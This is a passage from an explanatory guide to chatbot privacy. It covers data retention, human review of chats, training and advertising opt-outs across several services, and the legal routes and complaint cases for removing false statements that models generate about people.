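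Article 48 also complicates handing chats to the publishers. Under it, a foreign judgment that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. The article leaves other grounds for transfer open, and Article 49 allows transfers for legal claims, but again only if they are necessary.

No European court or regulator appears to have ruled on the preservation order. OpenAI publicly answered the question of whether it violated the GDPR by saying that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand. The October agreement made the question less urgent but did not settle it. Europeans who suspect that a legal hold covers their data can request deletion and ask which exception the company relies on.

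### Chats that people have read

In September 2026, 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies as part of Project Lily. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors do not see usernames. But they may see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows what else she has used ChatGPT for and where she may live.

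OpenAI first removes personal details with a program called Privacy Filter. OpenAI says the filter can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers. A memory summary is difficult for any such filter because it is meant to describe one person. For example, the summary "Training manager, formerly a pharmacy assistant, runs half marathons, has an irregular heartbeat" contains no name, but a colleague would probably recognise the person.

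In August 2025, contractors who reviewed chats with Meta AI told reporters that the chats contained phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies that users had sent (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*). Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what contractors see, but that its policies allow those working on personalisation to access certain personal information.

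Deleting a chat may not delete the reviewer's copy. Google stores reviewed Gemini chats separately from the user's account, so the delete button does not remove them. Christakis found that Google keeps these copies for up to three years. Google warns Gemini users about human review on screen, but when 404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users about human review, the company replied only after the article came out, pointing to a help page.

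The EU's Court of Justice decided EDPS v SRB, a case under the parallel rules for EU institutions, in September 2025. It held that when an organisation collects personal data, it must tell the people concerned who will receive it, even if the recipient cannot identify them. OpenAI must therefore tell users about its contractors even if the contractors see no usernames.

The ruling does not decide whether a company must erase reviewed copies. If the company still has the original chat, it should be able to find the copy by comparing the text, which makes it harder for the company to claim that it cannot identify the user. It can no longer make this comparison once both the chat and its link to the account are gone. Someone worried about a particular chat is therefore better off asking the company to erase the reviewed copies before deleting the original. If they have already deleted it, they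 can quote a distinctive sentence from an old export to help the company find the copy.

### Safety records

A company can erase the text of a chat but keep the score that an automated classifier gave it. Anthropic's retention period for these scores is seven years, as Christakis reported. Its 2025 policy also allowed it to keep a chat flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. OpenAI gives no general time limit for chats it keeps for security reasons.

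Companies have good reason to keep some of these records. Otherwise, someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon in small steps could delete each chat and start again. But classifiers make mistakes. If the runner's young nephew found a packet of blood pressure tablets and she asked how many would be dangerous, a classifier might score the question as a sign of self-harm. If the company kept only the score, nobody could later see that she was asking about her nephew.

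She would probably learn of the score only through an access request. If the company confirms it has one, she can dispute it under Article 16 and add a statement explaining the context. Her own copy of the chat would be the best evidence. A company may withhold details that would help people evade its checks, but this is a weak reason to refuse to confirm that a record exists.

### De-identified chats

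OpenAI exempts de-identified chats from deletion, so it keeps any copy that it de-identified before the user deleted the chat. If the user deletes the chat first, OpenAI should erase it. OpenAI doesn't specify when it de-identifies chats, so a user cannot know whether she has deleted hers in time. The reasons for making such copies include training and research. OpenAI told the New York court that it always de-identifies customers' chats before analysing their content, and gave the example of a million messages that it had used to study how people use ChatGPT.

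The exception exists because data protection law covers only information about identifiable people. California's law treats data as de-identified if nobody can reasonably link it to a particular person, and if the company publicly promises not to re-identify it and binds anyone who receives it to the same rule. Removing a name and an account number may not be enough to meet that test or the GDPR's.

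OpenAI itself made this argument to Stein. It explained that its process for the 20 million chats removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but was not designed to remove medical details, finances or confidential source code. It also cited AOL, an internet company that published the searches of 650,000 users in August 2006 after removing their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches.

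These arguments seem to conflict with OpenAI's deletion policy. If de-identified chats were still too private to show to lawyers under a confidentiality order, it is hard to see why users should lose the right to have them erased. OpenAI could answer that it keeps its own copies in-house, or that it de-identifies them more thoroughly than it did the sample. Keeping copies in-house is a security measure and does not make the chats anonymous. More thorough de-identification might, but OpenAI would have to show how.

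Users can reduce the risk by leaving out details that identify them, such as the combination of an employer, a town and a rare illness, and by removing their name from documents before uploading them. This is easier than getting back a copy that nobody can connect to them anymore.

### Shared links

A shared link opens a web page that shows a chat to anyone who has the address. In the summer of 2025, users found some of these pages in Google search results. ChatGPT's sharing menu had a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note that the chat could then appear in web searches. PogoWasRight's *ChatGPT Leaks* suggests that not everyone who ticked it understood what this meant. Someone who only wanted a friend to find the chat could easily have misread the label.

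A researcher collected nearly 100,000 of these chats, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. OpenAI did not dispute the figure. It removed the feature, which its security chief called a "short-lived experiment", and pointed out that users had to opt in. Removing the feature did not affect the researcher's copy.

Later that August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok. Those users had less warning, because pressing Grok's share button created a public page that search engines could find, without a separate checkbox.

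Users can withdraw a link themselves. As of 2025, ChatGPT listed shared links under Settings > Data controls > Shared links, and Grok had a similar list on its website. It is best to do this in the following order:

1. Delete the link from the list of shared links, without assuming that deleting the chat is enough.
2. Open the old address in a private browser window to check that the page has gone.
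3. Search for a distinctive phrase from the chat, in quotation marks, on more than one search engine.
4. If a result remains, ask the search engine to remove it. Google has a form for outdated results that anyone can use.

A user who has forgotten what she shared can check the file of shared conversations in her ChatGPT export. Withdrawing a link does not remove a chat that someone has already saved, photographed or imported into their own account.

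European users can also rely on Article 17, which requires a controller that has made personal data public and must erase it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. A chatbot company might reply that the user published the chat herself, which is a better defence for an ordinary shared link than for a page that Grok exposed to search engines without a clear warning. She can also write directly to the search engine or to a website that has copied the chat.

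## Keeping chats out of training and advertising

Deleting a chat erases the stored text, but it does not change a model that has already learned from it. Someone who wants to keep a conversation out of training has to act before the company uses it, and companies do not tell users when that happens. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026, opting out protects only new conversations. Anthropic warns that switching off its training setting may not affect training that is already under way. It therefore makes sense to change the setting first and then delete old chats, since the company may not have used all of them yet.

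Training on a chat creates a small risk that the model will later repeat part of it to someone else. In an experiment published in February 2026 and cited by Christakis, researchers at Stanford and Yale got Google's Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book by giving it a short opening passage and repeatedly asking it to continue. A stranger would not know the opening words of the runner's chat about her tablets, and Christakis notes few documented cases of a chatbot revealing another user's private conversation. The risk to any one chat is probably low, but the runner cannot measure it.

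### Opting out, opting in and objecting

Under an opt-in, a company may use chats only after the person agrees, while under an opt-out it uses them until the person refuses. An objection under Article 21 of the GDPR is a demand that a company stop a use whose legal basis is "legitimate interests", which is the basis OpenAI relies on for training.

ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Grok each have a switch that lets users opt out of training. For a European user, turning it off achieves most of what an objection would and is easier, because she doesn't have to give reasons for the company to weigh against its own. Meta has no such switch. Europeans can object through a form, but American users have neither a switch nor a form.

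Chatbot providers mostly offer real opt-ins to other groups. They don't train on business customers' chats unless the organisation agrees, and in 2025 Google trained on the Gemini chats of teenagers aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.

Christakis found that when Anthropic asked existing Claude users to choose their setting in 2025, the toggle was on by default, inside a notice they had to accept to continue. The setting is sometimes called an opt-in, including by Tom's Guide, because users were asked to choose, but someone who pressed "accept" without touching the toggle had only failed to opt out. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Planet49, a case about cookies, that a pre-ticked box does not amount to consent.

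A written objection is still useful for data that the switch does not cover. The runner could tell OpenAI that her older chats contain health information and her doctor's name, and ask it to keep them out of future training. She could also ask OpenAI under Article 18 to stop using those chats while it considers her objection. People without an account can also object in writing to training on web pages about them.

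### The settings in seven services

Training was on by default in six of these services. DeepSeek's policy allows training on chats, but Christakis could not determine how its default setting works. The ChatGPT steps come from OpenAI. The steps for the other services come from Christakis (February 2026) and Tom's Guide (July 2026), so the menus may have changed since then.

| Service and date | How to stop training on new chats | Kind of choice | Cost or gap |
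|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2026 | Settings > Data controls > switch off "Improve the model for everyone" | Opt-out | No loss of history; ratings override it |
| Gemini, February 2026 | Gemini Apps Activity > switch off "Keep Activity" | Opt-out | No lasting chat history |
| Claude, July 2026 | Settings > Privacy > switch off "Improve Claude for everyone" | Opt-out | No loss of history; flagged chats excepted |
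| Copilot, July 2026 | Profile icon > profile name > Privacy > Training on conversation activity | Opt-out | None stated |
| Meta AI, July 2026 | EU and UK: objection form in the Privacy Center. US: none | Objection | Meta reviews each request |
| Grok app, July 2026 | Settings > Data Controls > switch off training | Opt-out | Does not cover X; ratings override it |
| Grok on X, February 2026 | Settings and privacy > Privacy and safety > Grok & Third-party Collaborators > untick training | Opt-out | Does not cover the Grok app |
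| DeepSeek, February 2026 | The policy mentions an opt-out but gives no steps | Unclear | Not stated |

ChatGPT users can also select "do not train on my content" in the Privacy Portal. The setting covers the whole account, on every device (OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*). Voice mode has a separate control (OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*), and Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, has one for training on a user's full working environment. As of October 2026, OpenAI includes images and files in the content it may use, so the setting also matters for the runner's blood test.

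Grok users have both their chats and their public posts on X to protect. X, which offers Grok, trains on public posts even from people who have never opened the chatbot. Its terms of service, as revised in January 2026, give the company a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this could undermine the setting that lets users opt out of training, though a company that trained on a European's chats after she had opted out would struggle to defend itself by citing general terms.

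Even after a user opts out of training, most companies reserve the right to use their chats for security, which can include training the classifiers that detect abuse. Anthropic may use flagged conversations from users who have opted out to improve these classifiers and for safety research. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic's policy does not define what triggers a flag or commit the company to telling the user. If the runner's question about her nephew and the tablets set off a classifier, the chat could be used to train the next version of that classifier.

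### Ratings that override an opt-out

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. xAI has the same rule for Grok. Google's promise to Gemini users who have switched off activity also applies only if they haven't sent feedback.

Suppose the runner opts out of training in January. In March she discusses her irregular heartbeat in thirty messages, then asks for a recipe in the same chat. The recipe is bad and she presses thumbs-down. Despite her opt-out, OpenAI may now train on all thirty messages about her heart.

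OpenAI explains this by saying that feedback is voluntary. A rating is also of little use to developers unless they can see the question and answer it refers to. But that only justifies using the rated answer and whatever is needed to understand it, and her diagnosis wasn't needed to understand the recipe. Few people would guess that a rating changes a privacy setting. Christakis found Grok's warning on a help page, not beside the setting itself.

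A user who has opted out is better off not pressing the rating buttons. She can instead tell the assistant that the answer was wrong, or copy the question into a new chat and rate the answer there. The file of rated answers in her ChatGPT export shows which conversations she has already rated.

### Losing chat history

In Gemini, one setting controls both history and training. If a user switches off "Keep Activity", Google stops training on her future chats unless she sends feedback, but it also keeps each chat for only up to 72 hours, after which she cannot return to it. Outside the European Economic Area and the UK, she also loses features that rely on saved chats, such as personalisation. Google has a separate control for recordings from Gemini Live, its voice mode, and does not train on these by default, but the transcripts still come under "Keep Activity".

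The design has some merit, because a chat that Google does not keep cannot leak. It suits someone who wants both privacy and an empty history. It works badly for someone who returns to the same conversation for weeks, perhaps to prepare for a medical appointment, because they have to choose between losing their notes and letting Google train on them.

ChatGPT users once faced a similar problem. To keep their chat history without having their chats used for training, they had to find a request form on OpenAI's privacy portal, according to Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT*. OpenAI then put the option in the settings, which suggests that Google could also separate chat history from training.

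Until it does, Gemini users can leave activity on for ordinary questions and ask sensitive ones in temporary chats, which Google does not train on, but they have to choose before they start typing.

### Thirty days or five years

Until September 2025, Anthropic did not train on consumer chats unless the user submitted feedback. When it changed this policy, it also made the storage period depend on the user's training setting. If the setting is on, Anthropic may keep chats in its internal systems for up to five years. If it is off, the limit is 30 days. With either setting, chats stay available in the user's own history until she deletes them.

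Deleting a chat ends the five-year retention period early. If the runner discusses her diagnosis with Claude on March 1, 2026 with training on, Anthropic may keep the chat until March 2031. If she deletes it on March 10, it should be gone by April 9. Deleting it would not undo any training Anthropic had done on it before then.

The new rules also cover a chat from before the change once the user continues it, and her current setting then applies. Someone who has training on and wants to add to a sensitive conversation from early 2025 without allowing its use for training can switch the setting off first.

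Anthropic said in August 2025 that models take years to develop and that longer storage also helps it improve its classifiers. These are reasons to keep some data for a long time, but the GDPR requires a company to justify the period for each purpose, and users who agree to help improve a model may not expect their data to be stored for five years. Anthropic does show new users the training choice when they sign up, which makes it easier to find than most companies' training settings.

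### What two studies of the policies found

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, analysed the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see which documents the chatbots showed to users. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand for practices such as training, storage and human review, and a second person checked each coder's work.

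They concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Anthropic was included only because it announced its change before the paper came out. The team judged that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing specific personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

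The paper is less consistent about opting out. Its summary table lists Google as offering a way to opt out, but the text groups Google with Meta as offering no clear way to do so. Perhaps the researchers were unsure whether to count a setting that also removes the chat history.

Even trained researchers had trouble finding the companies' rules. They needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and nearly every company described practices on secondary pages that its main policy left out. An ordinary user is therefore unlikely to find all the rules before asking a chatbot a question.

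Christakis covered three of the same companies nine months later and added xAI and DeepSeek. He collected policies, help pages and screenshots between February 1 and 23, 2026, and compared each service's default, its opt-out and what the user loses by opting out. He excluded business accounts, voice modes and users under 18. He also excluded Copilot and Meta AI because they are built into larger products. He agrees with King and colleagues on defaults, but because he also examined the interface, he identified the problem with ratings, which someone reading only the main policies could easily miss.

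Neither study could check whether companies keep opted-out chats out of their training data, or whether companies that reserve the right to train on uploaded files do so. Christakis reasonably treats vague wording as a finding in itself, but DeepSeek's vague wording doesn't show what the company does in practice.

### Proposals for better controls

Christakis proposes letting users keep their full history with training off, for a storage period that doesn't depend on the training choice. He also proposes separate controls for training, safety and analytics, which companies now tend to group together as "improvement", and he would stop a rating from silently cancelling an opt-out. ChatGPT already meets the first proposal and Claude meets half of it, so his proposals don't seem to require much new engineering.

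Christakis's most ambitious idea is a "Sealed Mode" for health and similar subjects. Chats in this mode would not be used for training or advertising. They would be stored only briefly, with very limited human review and encryption that restricts what the company's own staff can see. A temporary chat already provides some of this, but OpenAI can keep a copy for 30 days. Safety checks are hard to fit into this design, because someone planning harm would also prefer the sealed mode. Christakis wants to preserve those checks but leaves the technical design open.

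King and colleagues go further and would require companies to ask users to opt in. They argue that most people never change a default, so the default effectively decides for them. They also object to the label "Improve the model for everyone", which they think makes people feel guilty about refusing.

OpenAI says training on real conversations improves its models' accuracy, general ability and safety, and Microsoft argues that varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures. These benefits are plausible, and an opt-in would probably yield less data from a less typical group of people. But they don't justify making users search the settings to refuse when business customers don't have to do anything. A neutral question at sign-up, with neither answer preselected, would give the companies some of the data and users a real choice.

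### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to past chats, among other things. Personalisation was on by default, and if memory was also on, ChatGPT could use stored memories to choose ads.

The ad controls let users see their ad history and the interests that ChatGPT has recorded from their reactions to ads. Users can delete both separately from their chats, as Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* describes. A second toggle covers past chats and memory, but it was greyed out for the site's reviewer, who had switched memory off. A user who deletes a sensitive chat should clear this ad data too, since deleting the chat may not remove an interest recorded from the ads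 beside it.

With personalisation off, ChatGPT still shows ads based on the current chat, but OpenAI says it will not use other chats, ad history or saved topics to choose them. If the runner asks which shoes to buy for her half marathon, she may see a shoe ad whether personalisation is on or off. If it is on, she may also see one the following week while asking about a tax form.

OpenAI extended ads to 31 European markets on August 24, 2026, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Ads Arrive in Europe, Starting With the Free Tier* (2026). European users at first see ads based on the current chat, their rough location and their device, and OpenAI asks them before it personalises anything (Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*). KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), a German guide to the new privacy policy, lists three options for the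 Free and Go plans.

| Option in Europe, August 2026 | Data used | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Account data, content, past chats, use of ads, device | Consent |
| Generic ads | Current chat, location, time of day, device type | Legitimate interests |
| Free without ads, "with additional restrictions" | Not described | Not described |

The third option suggests that users can avoid ads without a paid plan, although The AI Downside says that only a paid plan, at €23 a month for Plus, removes them. In the American test, Free users could refuse ads in return for fewer daily messages. Europeans who object to ads may want to look for this option before they pay.

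They may also have a legal argument against the generic ads, because the right to object to direct marketing is absolute. OpenAI might reply that an ad based on the current chat is not direct marketing, because it is not aimed at a particular person. That reply is harder to defend when the ad depends on what the user has just typed and where they are.

### Meta, Snapchat and sensitive subjects

Meta has used conversations with its AI to select ads across its platforms since December 2025, and Tom's Guide found no way to opt out. An American who asks Meta AI about hiking boots can therefore expect the conversation to affect the ads she sees on Instagram. To prevent this, she would have to ask somewhere else.

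A German court has since limited this kind of advertising. Snapchat, a messaging app open to children from the age of 13, includes a chatbot called My AI. Before first use, the app showed a single notice that My AI might use users' information to improve products and personalise the service, including ads. Users confirmed it with "Okay" (Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*). The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Snap, arguing that the chatbot encourages people to share personal information (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (2026), *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen*).

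On September 17, 2026, the Cologne Regional Court ruled for the federation. It held that a company needs explicit consent to process sensitive data (the GDPR's special categories) from a chatbot, even if the user volunteered it, and that pre-ticked boxes are not consent (Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*).

This is a first-instance ruling about one app, but its reasoning could apply more widely. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for generic ads, and under that reasoning this would not be enough if the current chat is about an illness. The ruling could also rule out training by default, because millions of chats will include some about health, and a setting that is on by default is not explicit consent. Companies may answer that they filter out sensitive details first, but they would still have to process those details to find them.

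Two weeks after the ruling, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony publicly warned about the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026).

### Trackers on chatbot websites

Advertising companies may also receive data through trackers, small pieces of code that report what visitors do on a website. Researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Spain examined nine chatbots, including all seven in the settings table above. Kremer Legal's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026) reports that three of the nine websites passed automatically generated chat summaries to outside companies, and that five passed on links that opened the full conversation if its address was public. The trackers belonged to companies such as Google, Meta and TikTok.

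Unlike the policy studies, this research examined the services in operation. It does not show that the outside companies read the chats or used them for ads, and some trackers, such as Sentry's, mainly report software errors. But a summary such as "Irregular heartbeat and running" reveals a diagnosis even without the rest of the chat.

Training and ad settings may not stop these trackers. A user can refuse optional cookies when the site asks, use a browser that blocks trackers, and avoid creating public links to sensitive chats. European users can also use an access request to ask for the names of the companies that received their data.

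## Removing false or unwanted statements about a person from a model's answers

A chatbot can give strangers false information about someone who has never used it. That person can't change the answer through their settings and has to ask the company to act. The company's options depend on whether the statement came from patterns the model learned in training, a live web search or a guess.

### Where a statement comes from

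Suppose a colleague asks ChatGPT who the runner in Lyon is. The answer gives her home town correctly but includes a past doping ban and lists her age as 41. She is 36 and has never failed a drug test.

The home town could come from training. A model learns which words tend to follow others, so if enough web pages put her name near "Lyon", "Lyon" becomes a likely next word. OpenAI says this happens mostly with people who appear many times on the public internet. A few race results have much less effect. Staufer (2025) notes in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which makes it harder for them to reconstruct details unique to one person.

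The claim about the doping ban could come from a web search. The service finds pages that match the question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. A page may be wrong, or it may correctly describe another woman with the same name. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a convicted child abuser, apparently because his name appeared on reports of such trials, all of which could have been accurate.

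The age is probably a guess. A model that has learned nothing useful about a detail still produces a likely next word, and many ages are plausible.

| Origin | Typical sign | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in training | The same detail in many new chats, without web links | A filter on answers, or a change to the model |
| Live web search | Links beside the answer | Correcting or removing the page, or excluding it from the search |
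| Guess | The detail changes from one new chat to the next | A filter, or training the model to admit that it does not know |

These signs are only rough, because a model can repeat the same wrong guess. A fourth possibility is that the statement comes from ChatGPT's memory of the user or from their past chats. In that case only that user sees it, and they can fix it in the memory settings. The runner can rule this out by having a friend ask ChatGPT the same question from another account.

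### Checking what a model associates with a name

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents LMP2, a browser tool that shows people what models associate with their names. Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models, three open-source and five accessed through APIs, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to PPC Land (2026), they refined the tool with 20 people, then ran three studies with a total of 458 EU residents. The models produced accurate information about everyday people with some consistency, and most participants had little idea what a model would associate with them.

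A model can get several details right about a person who was not in its training data, because a name often reveals a person's sex and probable first language, and sometimes suggests a generation. A correct answer therefore does not prove that the model learned something about that person, and it should be compared with the answers the model gives for similar names. The companies' apps also add web search and filters, so their answers about the same person may differ from those of the model alone.

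The runner can do a crude version of this test herself. She tells ChatGPT not to search the web and asks for her home town in ten new chats, then does the same with an invented French name. If "Lyon" comes up nine times for her and twice for the invented woman, the model has probably learned the link. If it comes up about equally often for both, the model is guessing. The result is worth keeping because it helps answer the legal question of whether the model contains anything about her.

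### OpenAI's removal request

People can ask OpenAI to keep information about them out of ChatGPT's answers if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. As of June 2026, the procedure stood in OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. It is open to people without an account, and a legally authorised representative can apply for someone else. The steps are:

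1. Open the Privacy Portal and select "Make a Privacy Request", then "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses".
2. Give the personal details that appear in the answers, such as a name, email address or phone number.
3. Add links to the chats in which they appear, and the address of any web page that ChatGPT cited.
4. Explain precisely why the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date.
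5. Attach proof of identity, such as a government-issued ID, and a contact email address.

The chat links are awkward for people without an account, who may have to ask whoever saw the answer to create a link. Sharing a link also publishes the false statement, though only to a small extent. The person should keep a dated screenshot and delete the link once OpenAI has decided. The identity check is easier to justify here than for an access request from a logged-in account, because without it a politician's opponents could have accurate information about the politician removed.

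OpenAI weighs several factors in deciding each request, and no single factor is decisive. These include how accurate, old and sensitive the information is, how it affects the person, the person's role in public life, and the public interest in the information. OpenAI also considers whether the information comes from an official source, concerns a crime or alleged misconduct, or dates from the person's childhood.

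This balancing suits information that is true but unwanted. Suppose a retired cyclist served a doping ban in 2009 and now runs a bakery. His private life and the age of the ban favour removal, while the official record and any coaching work weigh against it. The balancing suits false statements less well, because the public has no interest in learning about a ban that never happened.

The main difficulty in getting a false statement removed is proving that it is false. OpenAI says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts and judges accuracy on what the person sends. That may be reasonable when two people dispute who founded a company, but it is harsh on someone who has to prove that he never committed a crime. In countries that issue extracts from the criminal register, an extract would be sufficient proof.

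The EU's Court of Justice ruled similarly on search engines in December 2022 (C-460/20). A person who wants a search engine to drop a link must show that the page is manifestly inaccurate, but only with evidence they can reasonably be expected to provide. The search engine need not investigate. OpenAI could cite that ruling when ChatGPT repeats a web page. The comparison fails when ChatGPT has composed the statement itself, because nobody else published the claim and the GDPR makes the controller responsible for showing that its data are accurate.

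OpenAI warns that it may decline a request for lawful reasons, and that removal from ChatGPT does not affect websites or search engines. It does not explain which technique it uses or whether the removal also covers other companies' products that run on its models, so people who want to know have to ask.

### The procedures at Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft

Other companies also accept requests about answers, but they explain less. The table is based on what they published in 2025, so the forms and wording may have changed.

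| Company | Where to ask | What the company offers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Request form in the Gemini help pages | People with rights under laws such as the GDPR can object, or ask for correction of inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers |
| Anthropic | privacy@anthropic.com | A reasonable effort to correct false personal data in Claude's answers, though it may not be technically feasible |
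| Meta | Privacy Center form on third-party information used for AI | A review under local law; the form asks for the prompt and a screenshot of the answer |
| Microsoft | General privacy form; separate Bing form for Europeans | Bing may block results for searches on a person's name |

Anthropic is the most open about the chance of failure, but under the GDPR technical difficulty excuses Anthropic no more than it excuses OpenAI. Meta's demand for a screenshot makes sense when a person has already seen the answer she objects to, but not when she wants Meta to stop using a web page about her before any answer repeats it. Microsoft's Bing form may also help with Copilot, which uses Bing for web searches, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

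Some of these limits are technical. A company may know a statement is false but have no record it can edit.

### Three cases against OpenAI

Lukasz Olejnik asked OpenAI for his data in March 2023 and also wanted it to correct ChatGPT's biography of him. The biography gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several he had not written. Instead of correcting these errors, OpenAI offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name. His lawyer, Gawronski, says that in its first message OpenAI had treated the request as complete on the basis of such a block.

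A block of this kind is a poor remedy for a researcher who publishes under his own name. It would have removed Gawronski's real papers from the answers along with the invented ones. He therefore argues that OpenAI also breached Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires companies to build data protection into a system's design. His argument has merit if a company can honour a correction only by erasing the person from the service. The Polish regulator does not seem to have decided his complaint yet.

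In the second case, ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy campaign group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of this person, who was unnamed but turned out to be its founder, Max Schrems. Fortune (2024) reported that Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and was told this was impossible. OpenAI also did not disclose where the date came from. According to noyb, OpenAI could not block the date without blocking all answers about him.

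The Austrian regulator tried to settle the dispute. In June 2024 OpenAI replied to Schrems's access request, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. In September the regulator concluded that it was not solely responsible for the case, which moved to Ireland. According to noyb's log of the proceedings, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the case reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025. It was still pending in late 2025, and no decision seems to have followed.

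Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it correctly said that he came from Trondheim and had three sons, and the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one. Holmen told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

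He complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the statement and adjust its model, to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and to fine the company. OpenAI said the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer called him a murderer (Dawn, 2025), but noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system.

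Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over this case too, because OpenAI's main European company is in Dublin. It was still handling the complaint in October 2026, when Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* summarised the dispute. After more than three and a half years, none of the three cases appears to have led to a published decision on whether OpenAI must correct what ChatGPT generates about a person.

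### Do model weights contain personal data?

noyb's claim that the murder story remains in the system depends on what the weights contain. If they contain personal data, Holmen's rights apply to the model itself. If they do not, his rights stop at what goes into ChatGPT and what comes out. Dubiniecki, in *ChatGPT, forget about me*, finds no clear consensus among regulators and technical experts.

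Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments of words and keeps only numerical relations between them. On this view, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply to the model, but they do apply to the prompts and answers of the service that uses it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that whether a model is anonymous depends on the case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting the personal data of people in the training set, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, even by accident, must be insignificant. A company that calls its model anonymous must be able to document this.

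California's AB 1008, which took effect on January 1, 2025, states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that are capable of outputting personal information. The wording seems to cover a model that reliably produces someone's address, but it does not specify what a company would have to do to delete the address from the model.

The strongest objection to all such claims is that a guess leaves no record to correct. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* compares ChatGPT's answer about Schrems's birth date to a date made up by a friend who is asked about someone else's birthday. Nobody would require the friend to explain where the date came from or to store the right one. Techdirt accepts that the complaint would make sense against a tool that retrieves stored data.

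The comparison shows why "correct the record" is the wrong instruction for a guess, but the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activity covers the friend and not OpenAI. The GDPR also covers far more than storage. Generating a sentence about a named person and sending it to a user is processing too, and information can be personal data even if it is false.

Holmen's case separates these positions better than the birth date does, because the answer mixed true and false details.

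| Position | The true details (Trondheim, three sons) | The murder story |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2024 | Not personal data in the weights; personal data in the answer | The same |
| EDPB, 2024 | Evidence that the model is not anonymous, if they came from training data | Not training data, so weak evidence about the model; still personal data in the answer |
| AB 1008, for a Californian in his position | Covered if the model can output them, unless they count as publicly available | Correction applies to information that a business "maintains", which a one-off guess may not be |
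| Guess objection | Covered only if the model learned them | Nothing to correct |

Much therefore depends on whether ChatGPT learned the true details or produced them by chance. The Decoder reported in 2025 that their origin was unclear. About one in 25 Norwegians lives in Trondheim, and about one in eight fathers of three has only sons. Even given that the man had three children, a guess at both details would be right only about once in 200 attempts. Such a coincidence is unlikely for any one person, but millions of people have typed their own names into ChatGPT, and they are more likely to take startling answers to a lawyer.

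Asking the model the same question many times would be better evidence than intuition of whether it held personal data about Holmen. Staufer defines personal data in a model as a link between a person, a property and a value that someone can recover from it, such as Holmen, home town, Trondheim. If the old version of the model gave Trondheim as his home town in most of a hundred fresh chats, and much less often for other Norwegian names, it held that link. The same test could show whether the model produced the murder story consistently or only by chance. noyb quotes only one conversation, and OpenAI is better placed to run the test because it may still have the old version.

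According to Jansen's article, whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A limerick in which Holmen robs a bank on the moon would not be personal data under this test, but the murder story clearly is, because it includes a date, a prison sentence and his real home town.

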